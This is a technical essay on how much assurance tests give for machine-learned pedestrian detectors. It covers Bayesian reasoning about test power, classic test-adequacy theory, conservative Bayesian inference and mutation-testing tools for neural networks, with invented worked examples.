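The probability of a fault can also be low after a pass on a weak test if it was low before the test. With a prior of 5% and a power of 30%, a pass leaves a 3.6% chance of a fault. That is slightly better than the 4% above, but nearly all of the assurance comes from the prior. The obvious source for a prior is the record of earlier detectors from the same team, which helps only if someone later checked those detectors with a stronger method than the same test.

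### One average for many faults

The formula has a single $w$, but power differs from fault to fault. Suppose the requirement allows at most 2% misses overall and 5% among wheelchair users, while the test counts only total misses and allows 20 in 1,000. The developers think that 27% of their detectors miss 3% of pedestrians of every kind, that another 3% have the wheelchair fault, and that none has both faults. The test has a power of 96.7% for the general fault and 0.4% for the wheelchair fault.

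After a pass, the probability of the general fault drops from 27% to about 1.2%. The probability of the wheelchair fault rises from 3% to 4%, because the test removes most detectors with the general fault but almost none with the wheelchair fault. (If the two faults occurred independently, it would stay at about 3%.) The average power, weighted by how common each fault is, is 87%. Using this average in the formula gives the correct total probability of a fault, about 5%, but does not show that most of it comes from the wheelchair fault. A plain average of the two powers, 49%, would give an incorrect total of 18%.

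So a figure for average power needs to come with a list of the faults it averages over and their weights. Any such list will omit some faults, and a fault deliberately hidden behind a rare trigger may escape any sampled test of practical size.

### Test sets that would prove a program correct

*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) gives conditions under which a passed test proves that a program has no errors. The conditions apply to the criterion, or rule, used to choose test sets. A criterion is reliable if all test sets that satisfy it lead to the same verdict. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes it. Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and one of its test sets passes. If the program had an error, then by validity at least one test set satisfying the criterion would fail,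 and by reliability they all would. Since one has passed, the program has no error.

The proof is sound, but the theorem is useful in practice only to someone who can show that a test is reliable. According to the survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements, reliability and validity. The survey also reports Weyuker and Ostrand's finding that any criterion has at least one of these properties for a given program, so having only one doesn't set a criterion apart. If some of the allowed test sets expose an error and others don't, the criterion is valid. If none does or all do, it is reliable.

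The assumption that a good program makes no errors does not hold for a learned function. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians would fail any criterion that was both valid and reliable, even if the requirement allowed it to miss 2%. In statistical form, validity means power above zero for every requirement-violating fault, and reliability means power close to 1. Burton and colleagues ask for a sample "capable of detecting" faults, which at its weakest means validity alone. A random sample from the operating profile is valid in this sense for every fault that can occur in use, because it could always happen to contain enough triggering inputs, but power close to 1 costs money.

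*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) refined the theory by dividing the inputs into subdomains. A subdomain is revealing if the program handles either all of its inputs correctly or none of them, so one test shows whether the program is correct on the whole subdomain. Learned functions rarely have such subdomains. Given three wheelchair users, the faulty detector would miss at least one 99% of the time, but a detector that misses 5% of wheelchair users, as the limit allows, would also miss at least one of three about 14% of the time, so a miss would not prove that a detector exceeds the limit.

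### Testability

In the early 1990s Jeffrey Voas and Keith Miller studied a property of programs they called testability, the probability that a program fails on a random test input if it contains a fault. If every possible fault in a program would cause a failure on at least 1% of inputs, 300 random tests would have at least a 95% chance of exposing any fault it contained. Passing the same number of tests is therefore stronger evidence that a program has no faults when its testability is higher.

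Testers can estimate a program's testability by disturbing its data at each location and measuring how often the disturbance affects the output. A trained network has no comparable list of locations where a fault could be. Its faults also have no natural minimum size, so a weakness could affect one pedestrian in ten or one in ten million.

The requirement can set a minimum failure rate for any function that violates it. A function that breaks a 2% overall limit fails on more than 2% of inputs. But for a 5% limit on a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of pedestrians, the minimum is 0.005% of all pedestrians, and a random sample would need about 60,000 pedestrians for a 95% chance of including even one failure in that subgroup. One miss would not show that the detector breaks the limit, since a detector that meets it also misses some people.

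### Partition against random testing

Most testers use partition testing, in which they divide the inputs into classes and test some from each. This feels more thorough than sampling at random. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) separates two aims that this practice mixes up, finding failures and gaining confidence. The 1988 version of the paper concludes that partition testing beats random testing only when the classes are drawn narrowly around expected faults and a failure there is likely. It also found that partition testing, as usually practised, has little value for gaining confidence from tests that pass.

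If class $i$ has failure rate $\theta_i$ and receives $n_i$ tests, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

For the wheelchair fault, a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians has a 55% chance of containing a triggering input. A sample with exactly one wheelchair user and 999 others has an 80% chance, because it always includes the subgroup. This method is called proportional partition testing, and *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) recounts how later studies turned to it. If each subgroup's share of the sample exactly matches its share in use, the chance of including a triggering input is never lower than with random sampling.

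Other ways of dividing the sample can make it less likely to reveal a fault than random sampling would. Suppose 90% of pedestrians appear by day, and a fault affects 1 in 1,000 of those and none at night. A random sample of 1,000 has a 59% chance of containing an input that triggers the fault. If the team expects trouble at night and splits the sample evenly between day and night, the chance falls to 39%.

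If one test passes from each of 1,000 equally common classes, the overall failure rate is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, the same bound that 1,000 passes on randomly chosen tests would give. But within any single class, the failure rate could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence, because only one test was run there.

These comparisons count a single failure as a success for the tester, who then looks for the bug. That approach doesn't work for a detector that fails somewhere in nearly every sample. Dividing the inputs into classes helps reveal faults in a learned function mainly when each class has its own limit and enough inputs to check it. The point about expected faults also applies to learned functions, which is a problem for anyone who wants a partition to catch unexpected ones.

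### Finding faults and delivering reliability

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often the function will fail in use. One paper they cite for this distinction is by Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, who argued in 1998 for comparing testing methods by delivered reliability, meaning how reliable the program is after the faults found in testing have been repaired.

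An invented example shows why the ranking can change. A program has a large fault that affects 1 input in 100 and a small one that affects 1 in 100,000. A debugging method has a 20% chance of finding the large fault and a 99% chance of finding the small one, so it has a 99.2% chance of finding at least one. A test on 300 random inputs from ordinary use has a 95% chance of finding the large fault and almost no chance of finding the small one. The debugging method is more likely to find a fault, but after repairs the program still fails on average on 0.8% of inputs, compared with 0.05% after the random test.

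The argument assumes that programmers can remove a fault they have found without changing anything else. Retraining a network on more images of wheelchair users changes its weights throughout. It may reduce the fault without removing it, and it may make the detector worse at something the test had already covered. The old test results therefore describe only the network as it was before retraining. Delivered reliability is also an average, so missing nearly everyone in a rare subgroup has little effect on it, but would be a significant fault under a limit set for that subgroup.

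### Conservative Bayesian inference

A prior such as 30% is hard to defend. A full prior for the failure rate is harder still, because it assigns a probability to every possible rate, and after a test with no failures the answer may depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor chose without a reason. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with those parts gives the worst answer.

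Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for two things. The first is a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate $X$ is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. It could come from simulation, from checks on simpler backup systems, or from the share of similar systems that turned out well. The second is a floor below which the rate can't lie, since tyres burst even on a car with perfect software. After $n$ tests without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the rate is within a limit $p$, higher than the goal, is

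$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The worst prior puts the good systems exactly at the goal and the bad ones just over the limit. The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that a system barely over the limit passes, which is one minus the test's power for the violation hardest to catch. By Bayes' rule, each failure-free test shifts the odds slightly towards the goal.

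Zhao and colleagues consider deaths per mile driven by autonomous vehicles. The limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. One who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The usual calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. The main question is then whether the initial 90% confidence is justified, which can't be determined from the road test. No amount of testing can justify claiming a death rate below the goal, because nothing in the prior supports one.

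Learned functions change with every retraining, and Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much of the evidence for an old version still applies to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven its required 69 million miles without a death. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to be 90% confident that the new version meets the goal.

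The method requires much more testing once failures occur. For a limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, with 43 deaths observed, the conservative calculation requires 78.9 billion miles and the classical one 4.97 billion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving and can fail through a false alarm or a missed danger. They find that if the assessor has set a floor only for the two failure rates combined, a single failure of known type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This happens because the prior permits good monitors that only ever fail in the other way, and such monitors could not have produced the observed failure.

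If the log records that a failure occurred but not its type, the same assessor gets a finite recovery time. This result is more favourable than the one from the more detailed log, but that is not a good reason to prefer the poorer data. Separate floors for the two types also make recovery possible, but they need their own evidence.

A pedestrian detector that misses 1% of people in single images will almost never get through a test of useful length without a failure. The method suits the detector better if a failure means losing track of a pedestrian for a whole encounter, or if the requirement applies to the vehicle.

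### When a long run of passes counts against the test

These calculations treat tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for an assessor who doubts this assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another. If $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent and $n$ of them all pass with probability $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda=1$, every test repeats the first outcome, and the probability that all pass is $1-x$ for any $n$. A system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with probability 99.99%.

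Salako and Zhao tried three priors with an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000, allowing a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. Allowing for negative correlation had no visible effect. When they allowed for positive correlation, worst-case confidence rose with the number of passes, levelled off, and then fell towards zero. If results are independent, even a good system should fail eventually, so an extremely long run without failures becomes better evidence that the tests couldn't have failed. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be too easy, or that the oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, may be wrong. In a pedestrian test, the equivalents are near-identical video frames and annotators who overlook the same people as the detector.

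The collapse is a worst case and occurs only after very many tests. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the problem is much milder if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. An assessor can do this for a small conventional program, but it is hard to justify for a trained classifier. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper assumes that the failure probability is above zero.

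### A reliability model for classifiers

Dong and colleagues use another method, which needs no prior for the failure rate. It estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from the operating profile. They divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label, then weight each cell's error rate by its share of use, as in a stratified estimate. They estimate the shares from a dataset that is supposed to follow the operating profile. To estimate the error rates, they generate new inputs inside each cell and check the classifier's labels, which in effect tests many slight variations of each test image. They then combine the estimates and their variances into an upper confidence limit.

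The method uses failure-free tests to estimate each cell's error rate, and its simplest version gives them too much weight. If the function handles every input generated in a cell correctly, the estimated error rate and its variance are both 0, whether there were ten inputs or ten thousand. After ten inputs, however, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate, which the rule of three approximates, is still about 26%.

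A more serious difficulty for fault detection is that the method gives each cell without labelled data the label that the classifier most often predicts there. A classifier that predicts the same wrong label throughout such a cell is therefore scored as making no errors there. Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than chance in every cell, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if it performs very badly in some regions. In their introductory example, with points in a square, the estimated error probability is 0.49%, while the ordinary test error is 1.8%. They attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, but using the classifier's own predictions to label cells without data would also lower the estimate.

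For images there are far too many cells to examine, so the method samples small regions around images already in the dataset. If the dataset has no wheelchair users, the sampled regions won't have any either. The model can reveal that a detector is fragile near the test images, which an ordinary score does not show, but it is no better than the original sample at revealing faults in regions without data. Dong and colleagues suggest that their estimate can supply the prior for a Bayesian calculation with road-test data, but the prior would then have the same limitation.

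### Very low failure rates

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing can't show that some life-critical software meets its required failure rate. By the rule of three, a required rate of one failure in a billion hours calls for three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than three centuries.

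Bayesian reasoning doesn't remove the obstacle unless the prior already contains most of the answer. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an assessor who begins with no preference among failure rates gains very little. If all failure probabilities are equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ tests without a failure the chance that the next $n$ will also pass is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1}$$

or about one half. A year without failures gives roughly even odds of another such year. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst case of this same quantity, the probability of failure-free operation in the future, when the assessor can state only part of a prior.

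Testing is practical for less strict targets. Salako and Zhao give the example of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands requires between 10,000 and 100,000 failure-free tests. That was the target for the hardwired backup, while the target for the software-based primary system was 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The learned component in Pai's airfield example may fail in at most 2 flights in 10,000. About 15,000 independent flights without a failure would support that limit at 95% confidence. A simulator could run that many, but the results would support the limit only if the simulator reproduced the conditions in which the component fails.

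## Experiments that plant faults and count how many the sample catches

A team with a large collection of faulty detectors could measure how well its test detects faults by running it on each one. Such collections are scarce because people can rarely reproduce the faults that others report. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites researchers who reproduced the faults in only 3.48% of the relevant GitHub issues and 2.93% of the Stack Overflow posts. A team without such a collection can plant faults instead.

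Programmers have planted faults to check their tests since the 1970s, a practice called mutation testing. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the changed copy, called a mutant. If any result differs from the original program's, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. A surviving mutant may point to a gap in the tests, or it may be an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025, *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*).

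Trusting the score depends on two assumptions that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward stated in 1978. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble real mistakes. The other, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones. The evidence for relying on the score is good for ordinary software. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies of Java projects and of production code at Google in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real bugs.

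With a learned function, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the original function in the normal way.
2. Make mutants, either by changing the training data or training program and training again, or by changing the weights of the trained function.
3. Run the test sample on the original and on every mutant.
4. Count the mutants that the sample tells apart from the original, under a stated counting rule.

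### Faults planted before and after training

A fault planted before training imitates a mistake developers might make, such as mislabeling some images, leaving some out, or setting the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) too low. The mistake then affects what the function learns. Faults can also be planted after training. A tool might add random noise to some weights, set a neuron's output to zero or reverse its sign. This takes seconds because nothing has to be retrained, but no developer would make such a mistake by hand.

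Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, offered eight operators (types of change) of each kind. They stress that they designed the operators to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults directly. They also found the traditional score too coarse. A large sample nearly always contains at least one image that the original model classifies correctly and a given mutant does not, so almost any large sample catches almost every mutant. They therefore counted the classes in which a sample catches each mutant. For a classifier with ten classes, the score is the total of these counts divided by ten times the number of mutants.

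To check the score, Ma and colleagues compared samples spread evenly over all ten classes with samples drawn mostly from one class. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects such as cats and aeroplanes). The even samples scored higher in every comparison. This result was almost inevitable because the score counts classes, and a tally of the labels would have revealed the same imbalance.

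In 2021, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella built DeepCrime, which plants faults only before training. They derived its operators from studies of real faults, including their own taxonomy of 92 fault types, and implemented 24 of those operators. These include mislabelling, deleting or adding noise to part of the training data, lowering the learning rate, and changing the number of passes through the data.

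Before either tool could plant the wheelchair fault, someone would have to mark the wheelchair users in the training images. DeepMutation can delete a specific type of training data, and DeepCrime can remove some examples from the rarer classes, but a pedestrian detector puts all pedestrians in one class.

### Killing probability, mutation score and sensitivity

Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two functions trained in the same way give different answers on some images. A single mutant that errs where the original didn't may therefore owe the error to chance. The remedy is to train several copies of both. If $o_i$ is the $i$-th copy of the original and $m_i$ the $i$-th copy of the mutant, the killing probability of a test input $t$ is the share of the $n$ pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong:

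$$KP_m(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[o_i(t)\text{ is right and }m_i(t)\text{ is wrong}\big]$$

If this happens in four pairs out of five, the killing probability is 0.8. This probability can be above zero even for a "mutant" with no planted fault, because any retraining may cause the function to fail on an image it only just got right before.

DeepCrime applies the same idea to whole samples. It trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares their accuracies on the sample. The sample kills the mutant if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough relative to the spread between runs.

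Most operators have an adjustable strength, such as the share of training images that receive noise, and DeepCrime calls each setting a configuration. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, give its mutation score for one operator as

$$MS = \frac{|K(T_{\text{test}})\cap K(T_{\text{train}})|}{|K(T_{\text{train}})|}$$

where $K(T)$ is the set of configurations that the data $T$ kill. In their example, the training set kills every mutant with noise in at least 30% of the training images, and the test sample kills only those with at least 50%. The killed ranges are 0.7 and 0.5 wide, so the score is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

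A good mutant should separate good samples from poor ones. To measure this, the DeepCrime team took a full test set as the strong sample and made a weak one by keeping only the inputs on which the function was highly confident. The sensitivity of an operator is

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{MS_{\text{strong}}-MS_{\text{weak}}}{MS_{\text{strong}}}$$

In the same example, suppose the weak sample kills only mutants with noise in at least 90% of the images. Its score is 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, and the sensitivity is (0.71 − 0.14)/0.71, or 0.8. If both samples had killed the same mutants, the sensitivity would have been 0.

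Sensitivity is a property of the mutants, meaning that their scores drop when a sample loses its borderline images. A sample counts as poor by this measure only if it lacks borderline images, so one with plenty of them but no wheelchair users would count as strong.

### Faults that the training set can't show

DeepCrime's score leaves out every configuration that the training set fails to kill. The reasoning is that mutants should be most sensitive to the data they were trained on, so those that survive it are probably equivalent to the original model. This is a sensible way to remove harmless mutants, but it also removes some harmful ones.

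Suppose 0.1% of the pedestrians in the training set are wheelchair users, and someone plants the wheelchair fault by removing them before training. The original misses 1% of all pedestrians, and the mutant misses 80% of wheelchair users and 1% of the rest. On the full training set, the mutant's miss rate is 0.08 percentage points higher. If the miss rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, 20 runs of each would give a p-value of roughly 0.2, so the training set doesn't kill the mutant. A test sample with 200 wheelchair users among 1,000 pedestrians would show a difference of about 16 points and kill it easily. But the score counts only mutants that the training set also kills, so killing this one doesn't raise the sample's score.

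The score is even less informative if the training set contains no wheelchair users. The original may then have the fault itself, but mutation testing treats the original as correct. If the original and the mutant both miss a wheelchair user in an image, that counts as no difference between them. Under the killing-probability formula, an image that the original gets wrong can't kill a mutant, so inputs that would reveal the original's own faults add nothing to the score. A mutant might detect wheelchair users better than the original does, and that would not affect the score either.

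The assumption about training data also seems doubtful as a general rule. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 97.1% accurate on its training images and 78.3% accurate on test images. Mutants made before training misclassified 3.84% of a sample of 5,000 training images but 17.2% of 1,000 test images, even though both samples contained only images that the original classifier got right. Some of that difference is probably retraining noise, since a classifier that gets a fifth of all test images wrong must be close to getting many others wrong.

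A better denominator for a safety claim would include every mutant that a large, separately collected set of images can kill, even those the training set can't kill.

### Making the experiment cheaper

Retraining takes a long time even for small networks. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites a case in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours to produce and analyse mutants of one digit classifier. Changing weights directly avoids retraining but gives inconsistent results. When Kim and colleagues twice applied the same operator of DeepMutation++, DeepMutation's successor, to the same digit classifier, the accuracies of the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points.

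Their own tool, MuFF, changes weights more gently. It picks a random 5% of the weights and multiplies each by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so a weight can shrink but never change sign. A second operator does the same to the outgoing weights of selected neurons. MuFF starts at $\lambda = 0.5$, then uses a smaller $\lambda$ if the training set kills the mutant and a larger one if the mutant survives. It halves the search range each time until it finds mutants that the data can only just kill. At each step it makes more copies until the average accuracy is stable, and stops testing that setting if this hasn't happened after 100 copies.

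Kim and colleagues compared the three tools on four tasks. The table gives the average sensitivity of each tool's operators.

| Task | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime | MuFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 19.9% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Recognising speakers by voice | 6.8% | 46.9% | 91.5% |
| Estimating the direction of gaze | 0.9% | 26.3% | 28.9% |
| Steering a simulated car | 40.0% | 50.0% | 88.8% |

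A MuFF mutant took 339 seconds on average, 61 times faster than a DeepCrime mutant, which took 20,545 seconds (5.7 hours). DeepMutation++ took 23 seconds.

DeepCrime's 50% for steering is an average over only four operators, two with a sensitivity of 0 and two with 100%. The tools also give an operator 100% sensitivity when the weak sample yields no usable mutants. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary runs, this sometimes happened because every mutant was too unstable to judge, so the score gave little information about the weak sample. A mutant that is sensitive to the choice of images may still behave unlike any fault that training would produce. Kim and colleagues compared the networks' internal activity and found that MuFF's mutants differ clearly from DeepCrime's.

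Another way to save time is to make fewer mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski choose them by two measures. Realism is how closely a mutant's errors match those of a real fault in the same program. Resistance is how hard the mutant is to kill:

$$\text{resistance} = (1-S)(1-G)$$

Here $S$ is the mutant's average killing probability over the sample. $G$ is high if the inputs that kill this mutant also kill most others. A mutant with $S = 0.1$, killed mainly by inputs on which the average mutant has a killing probability of 0.4, has a resistance of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

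The two measures were largely unrelated, so a mutant that is hard to kill is not especially likely to be realistic. Ahmed and Makedonski used 62 real faults to find the types of configuration that most often score above the median on both. They then tried the selection on 24 other faults, where it cut the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194. The share of mutants above the median on both measures rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, while the medians barely changed. Deleting mutants at random would also have left the medians roughly unchanged, so only the rise of 4.5 percentage points can be attributed to the selection.

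Lyons and Ghanbari group similar mutants and test one from each group. On eight small image classifiers, this cut the running time by 35% and changed the mutation score by about 2% on average. Mutating whole groups of similar neurons at once cut the time by 70% but lowered the score by 27%.

The score also depends on which mutants a team keeps, so the same sample will score lower against only hard-to-kill mutants than against easy ones. Hard-to-kill mutants are useful for finding gaps in a sample. DeepMetis, a tool from 2021, generates new test inputs to kill DeepCrime mutants that the existing sample misses. But as an estimate of detection power, the score is an average over the faults someone chose to plant, and a sample that DeepMetis has improved needs fresh mutants for a fair measurement.

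### Whether the analogy with software holds

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, object that researchers have carried mutation testing over from software to machine learning without checking which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. They compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then works on the code until it passes them. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the trained model to the program, and the labelled training examples to the tests. On this view, changing the learning rate changes the programmer, and mislabelling some training images changes the tests, to which the program then adapts. Mutation testing instead changes the program and keeps the tests fixed.

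They also argue that the two assumptions from 1978 don't simply transfer to machine learning. A training algorithm doesn't write nearly correct code with occasional slips, so it is unclear what a small, realistic mistake would be. Without knowing that, there is no obvious reason to expect a sample that catches planted faults to catch real ones.

DeepCrime's approach answers part of the objection, because people collect the labels and choose the learning rate, and they make small mistakes in otherwise competent work. Humbatova and colleagues had documented many of these mistakes. The objection is harder to answer for changes to trained weights, which don't correspond to a mistake anyone made.

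The analogy may not need to be exact for an acceptance test. The team wants to know how often its sample would reject a faulty function, and it can find out by testing faulty functions, whatever made them faulty. But it matters whether the planted faults resemble those that real training produces. Ahmed and colleagues agree that the classical assumptions don't carry over directly, and they treat this resemblance as something to measure.

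### Comparing planted faults with real ones

Ahmed and colleagues started with 221 faults from four public collections and kept the 86 that they could run in a single software environment, with test data and a corrected version for each. The 19 faults from CleanML were problems in training data, such as duplicates and missing values. The other 67 were faults in training programs, most often unsuitable activation functions or settings such as the learning rate. Of these, 25 came from DeepFD, 18 from DeepLocalize and 24 from defect4ML.

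For each fault, they trained five copies of the faulty version and five of the corrected one. They then made several copies of each mutant of the corrected version, using DeepCrime to make mutations before training and DeepMutation++ to make them after training. They ran DeepMutation++ twice, once with its default settings and once with settings that ranged up to very strong changes. They calculated the killing probability of every test input for every mutant $M$ and every real fault $F$.

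Two measures compare these probabilities. Coupling strength is the extent to which the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault:

$$CS = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(KP_M(t),KP_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t KP_M(t)}$$

Behavioural similarity also takes account of inputs that expose the real fault but don't kill the mutant:

$$IoU = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(KP_M(t),KP_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t \max\big(KP_M(t),KP_F(t)\big)}$$

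Suppose a sample has four inputs, with killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0 for the mutant and 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 for the real fault. If we take the smaller of the two probabilities for each input, the total is 1.0, and if we take the larger, it is 2.0. The mutant's probabilities add up to 1.2. The coupling strength is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, and the similarity is 1.0/2.0, or 0.5.

Faults planted before training were more realistic than weight changes on both measures. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 real faults, compared with 9 for the default weight changes and 21 for the stronger ones. For similarity, the counts were 64, 1 and 21. Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to the faults planted before training, which slightly favours them. The statistical tests don't depend on that choice, and they also showed clear differences (p < 0.001).

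Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but their median similarity was only 0.15 to 0.25. The typical planted fault therefore overlaps only slightly with the real one. Both measures were lower for faults in training data, which are closest to the wheelchair fault, than for faults in training programs.

A severe real fault can also cause high coupling strength. If a real fault makes the function fail on every input, $KP_F(t)$ is always 1 and every mutant has a coupling strength of 1, however little it resembles the fault. In the example with four inputs, the similarity would drop to 1.2/4, or 0.3. Many of the 86 faults are beginners' mistakes from Stack Overflow that can ruin a model entirely, so similarity is the more trustworthy measure here.

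Part of the advantage of planting faults before training may come from the retraining. The faulty versions and the DeepCrime mutants are all newly trained networks, so they will tend to get wrong the same images that any new training run gets wrong. A mutant made by changing weights starts from the original network and doesn't share those errors. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seeds, but training with a different learning rate or activation function proceeds differently even from the same seed. Comparing each real fault with retrained copies of the corrected version would show how much similarity arises without any planted fault.

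The 86 faults may also not all be independent. For instance, three of the collections each list a fault involving a wrong activation function in a 16-layer network trained on 979 examples. The three networks look like versions of one program.

These measures compare planted and real faults on single inputs, so even perfect figures would not establish how well a sample detects faults. Suppose a planted fault makes a detector miss children in dark coats and a real one makes it miss children in light coats. Their similarity is 0, but a sample with 200 children in varied clothes would probably catch both. To judge a sample, one would want to know whether samples that reject more planted faults also reject more real ones.

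The experiments also don't come close to a realistic perception system. All 86 faults concern classifiers, which pick one label per input. The models have 3 to 29 layers, and the tasks include handwritten digits, film reviews and the survival of Titanic passengers. The three faults closest to driving involve German traffic signs. Kim and colleagues' steering task uses camera images, but they come from a simulator, and only 9,792 of them were used for training. The largest network in Ma and colleagues' experiments has 1.1 million weights, whereas pedestrian detectors such as Cascade R-CNN have tens of millions. A detector also has to find an unknown number of people in each image, so it can fail by drawing a box in the wrong place or by drawing no box. None of these studies measured such failures.

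Computing time is one reason for the small scale. Making the mutants before training took days for several of the 86 programs. Earlier work put the computation at about 60 times that of changing weights in one comparison, and at about 150 times in the study that introduced the test-assessment method TEASMA. Ahmed and colleagues recommend using a limited number of mutants made before training and adding the more realistic kinds of weight change.

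### From killed mutants to rejected detectors

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, a mutant misses 1.5%, and the requirement allows 2%. With 20 training runs of each, a sample of 1,000 pedestrians would almost certainly kill the mutant, since the average counts of 10 and 15 misses would be far apart compared with the spread between runs. But the mutant meets the requirement, so a good test should pass it.

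A sample can also kill a mutant that violates the requirement and still have a substantial chance of accepting it. A mutant that misses 3% of pedestrians will look clearly worse than the original over 20 runs on 200 pedestrians. But under a rule that allows at most 4 misses in 200, each copy of the mutant has a 28% chance of passing. The mutation test can compare the mutant with a known original, while the acceptance test can only compare one detector's result on one sample with a limit.

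A more direct measure would use the acceptance decision instead of killing. The team would plant faults in its own training process, use a reference pool to determine whether each resulting detector meets the requirement, and then check whether the acceptance test gives the correct result. The reference pool is a set of labelled images much larger than the test sample, and it needs enough members of each subgroup that has its own limit.

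In an invented example, a team makes 200 mutants of its pedestrian detector and runs them on the reference pool, where 60 violate the requirement. It then applies its normal test sample and acceptance rule to all 200. The test rejects 45 of the 60, so the estimated detection power is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. It also rejects 14 of the 140 mutants that meet the requirement, a false-rejection rate of 10%.

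These two figures can be put into the formula for the chance of a fault after a pass. If 30% of the detectors the team develops have a requirement-violating fault, about 11% of those that pass still have one. The 30% can't be taken from the share of mutants that violate the requirement, although that share is also 30% (60 of 200), because it reflects only how many faults were planted and how severe they were.

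The report should also break down the 75% average by type of fault. For example, 40 of the 60 violating mutants might be worse at detecting everyone, because of mislabelled or missing images, and the test rejects 39 of them. The other 20 miss one subgroup, such as wheelchair users, and the test rejects 6. The power is then nearly 98% for general faults and 30% for subgroup faults, with an interval of about 15% to 52% for the latter. More subgroup mutants would narrow that interval, and more wheelchair users in the sample would raise the power.

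The confidence interval assumes independent mutants, but five mutants with slightly different amounts of label noise will often get the same verdict. If the 60 mutants come in groups of five, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 20 independent mutants, and the interval for the overall power widens to 53–89%. The remedy is to plant more kinds of fault, because more strengths of the same fault add little information.

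The reference pool also has sampling error. With 50,000 pedestrians, a measured miss rate near 2% has a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, so the pool can't reliably classify mutants whose miss rates are within about 0.1 points of the limit. For the 5% limit on wheelchair users, the standard error would be about 0.5 points even with 2,000 wheelchair users in the pool. The team could leave out the borderline mutants, but the estimated detection rate would then be too high, because the test is most likely to miss violations close to the limit.

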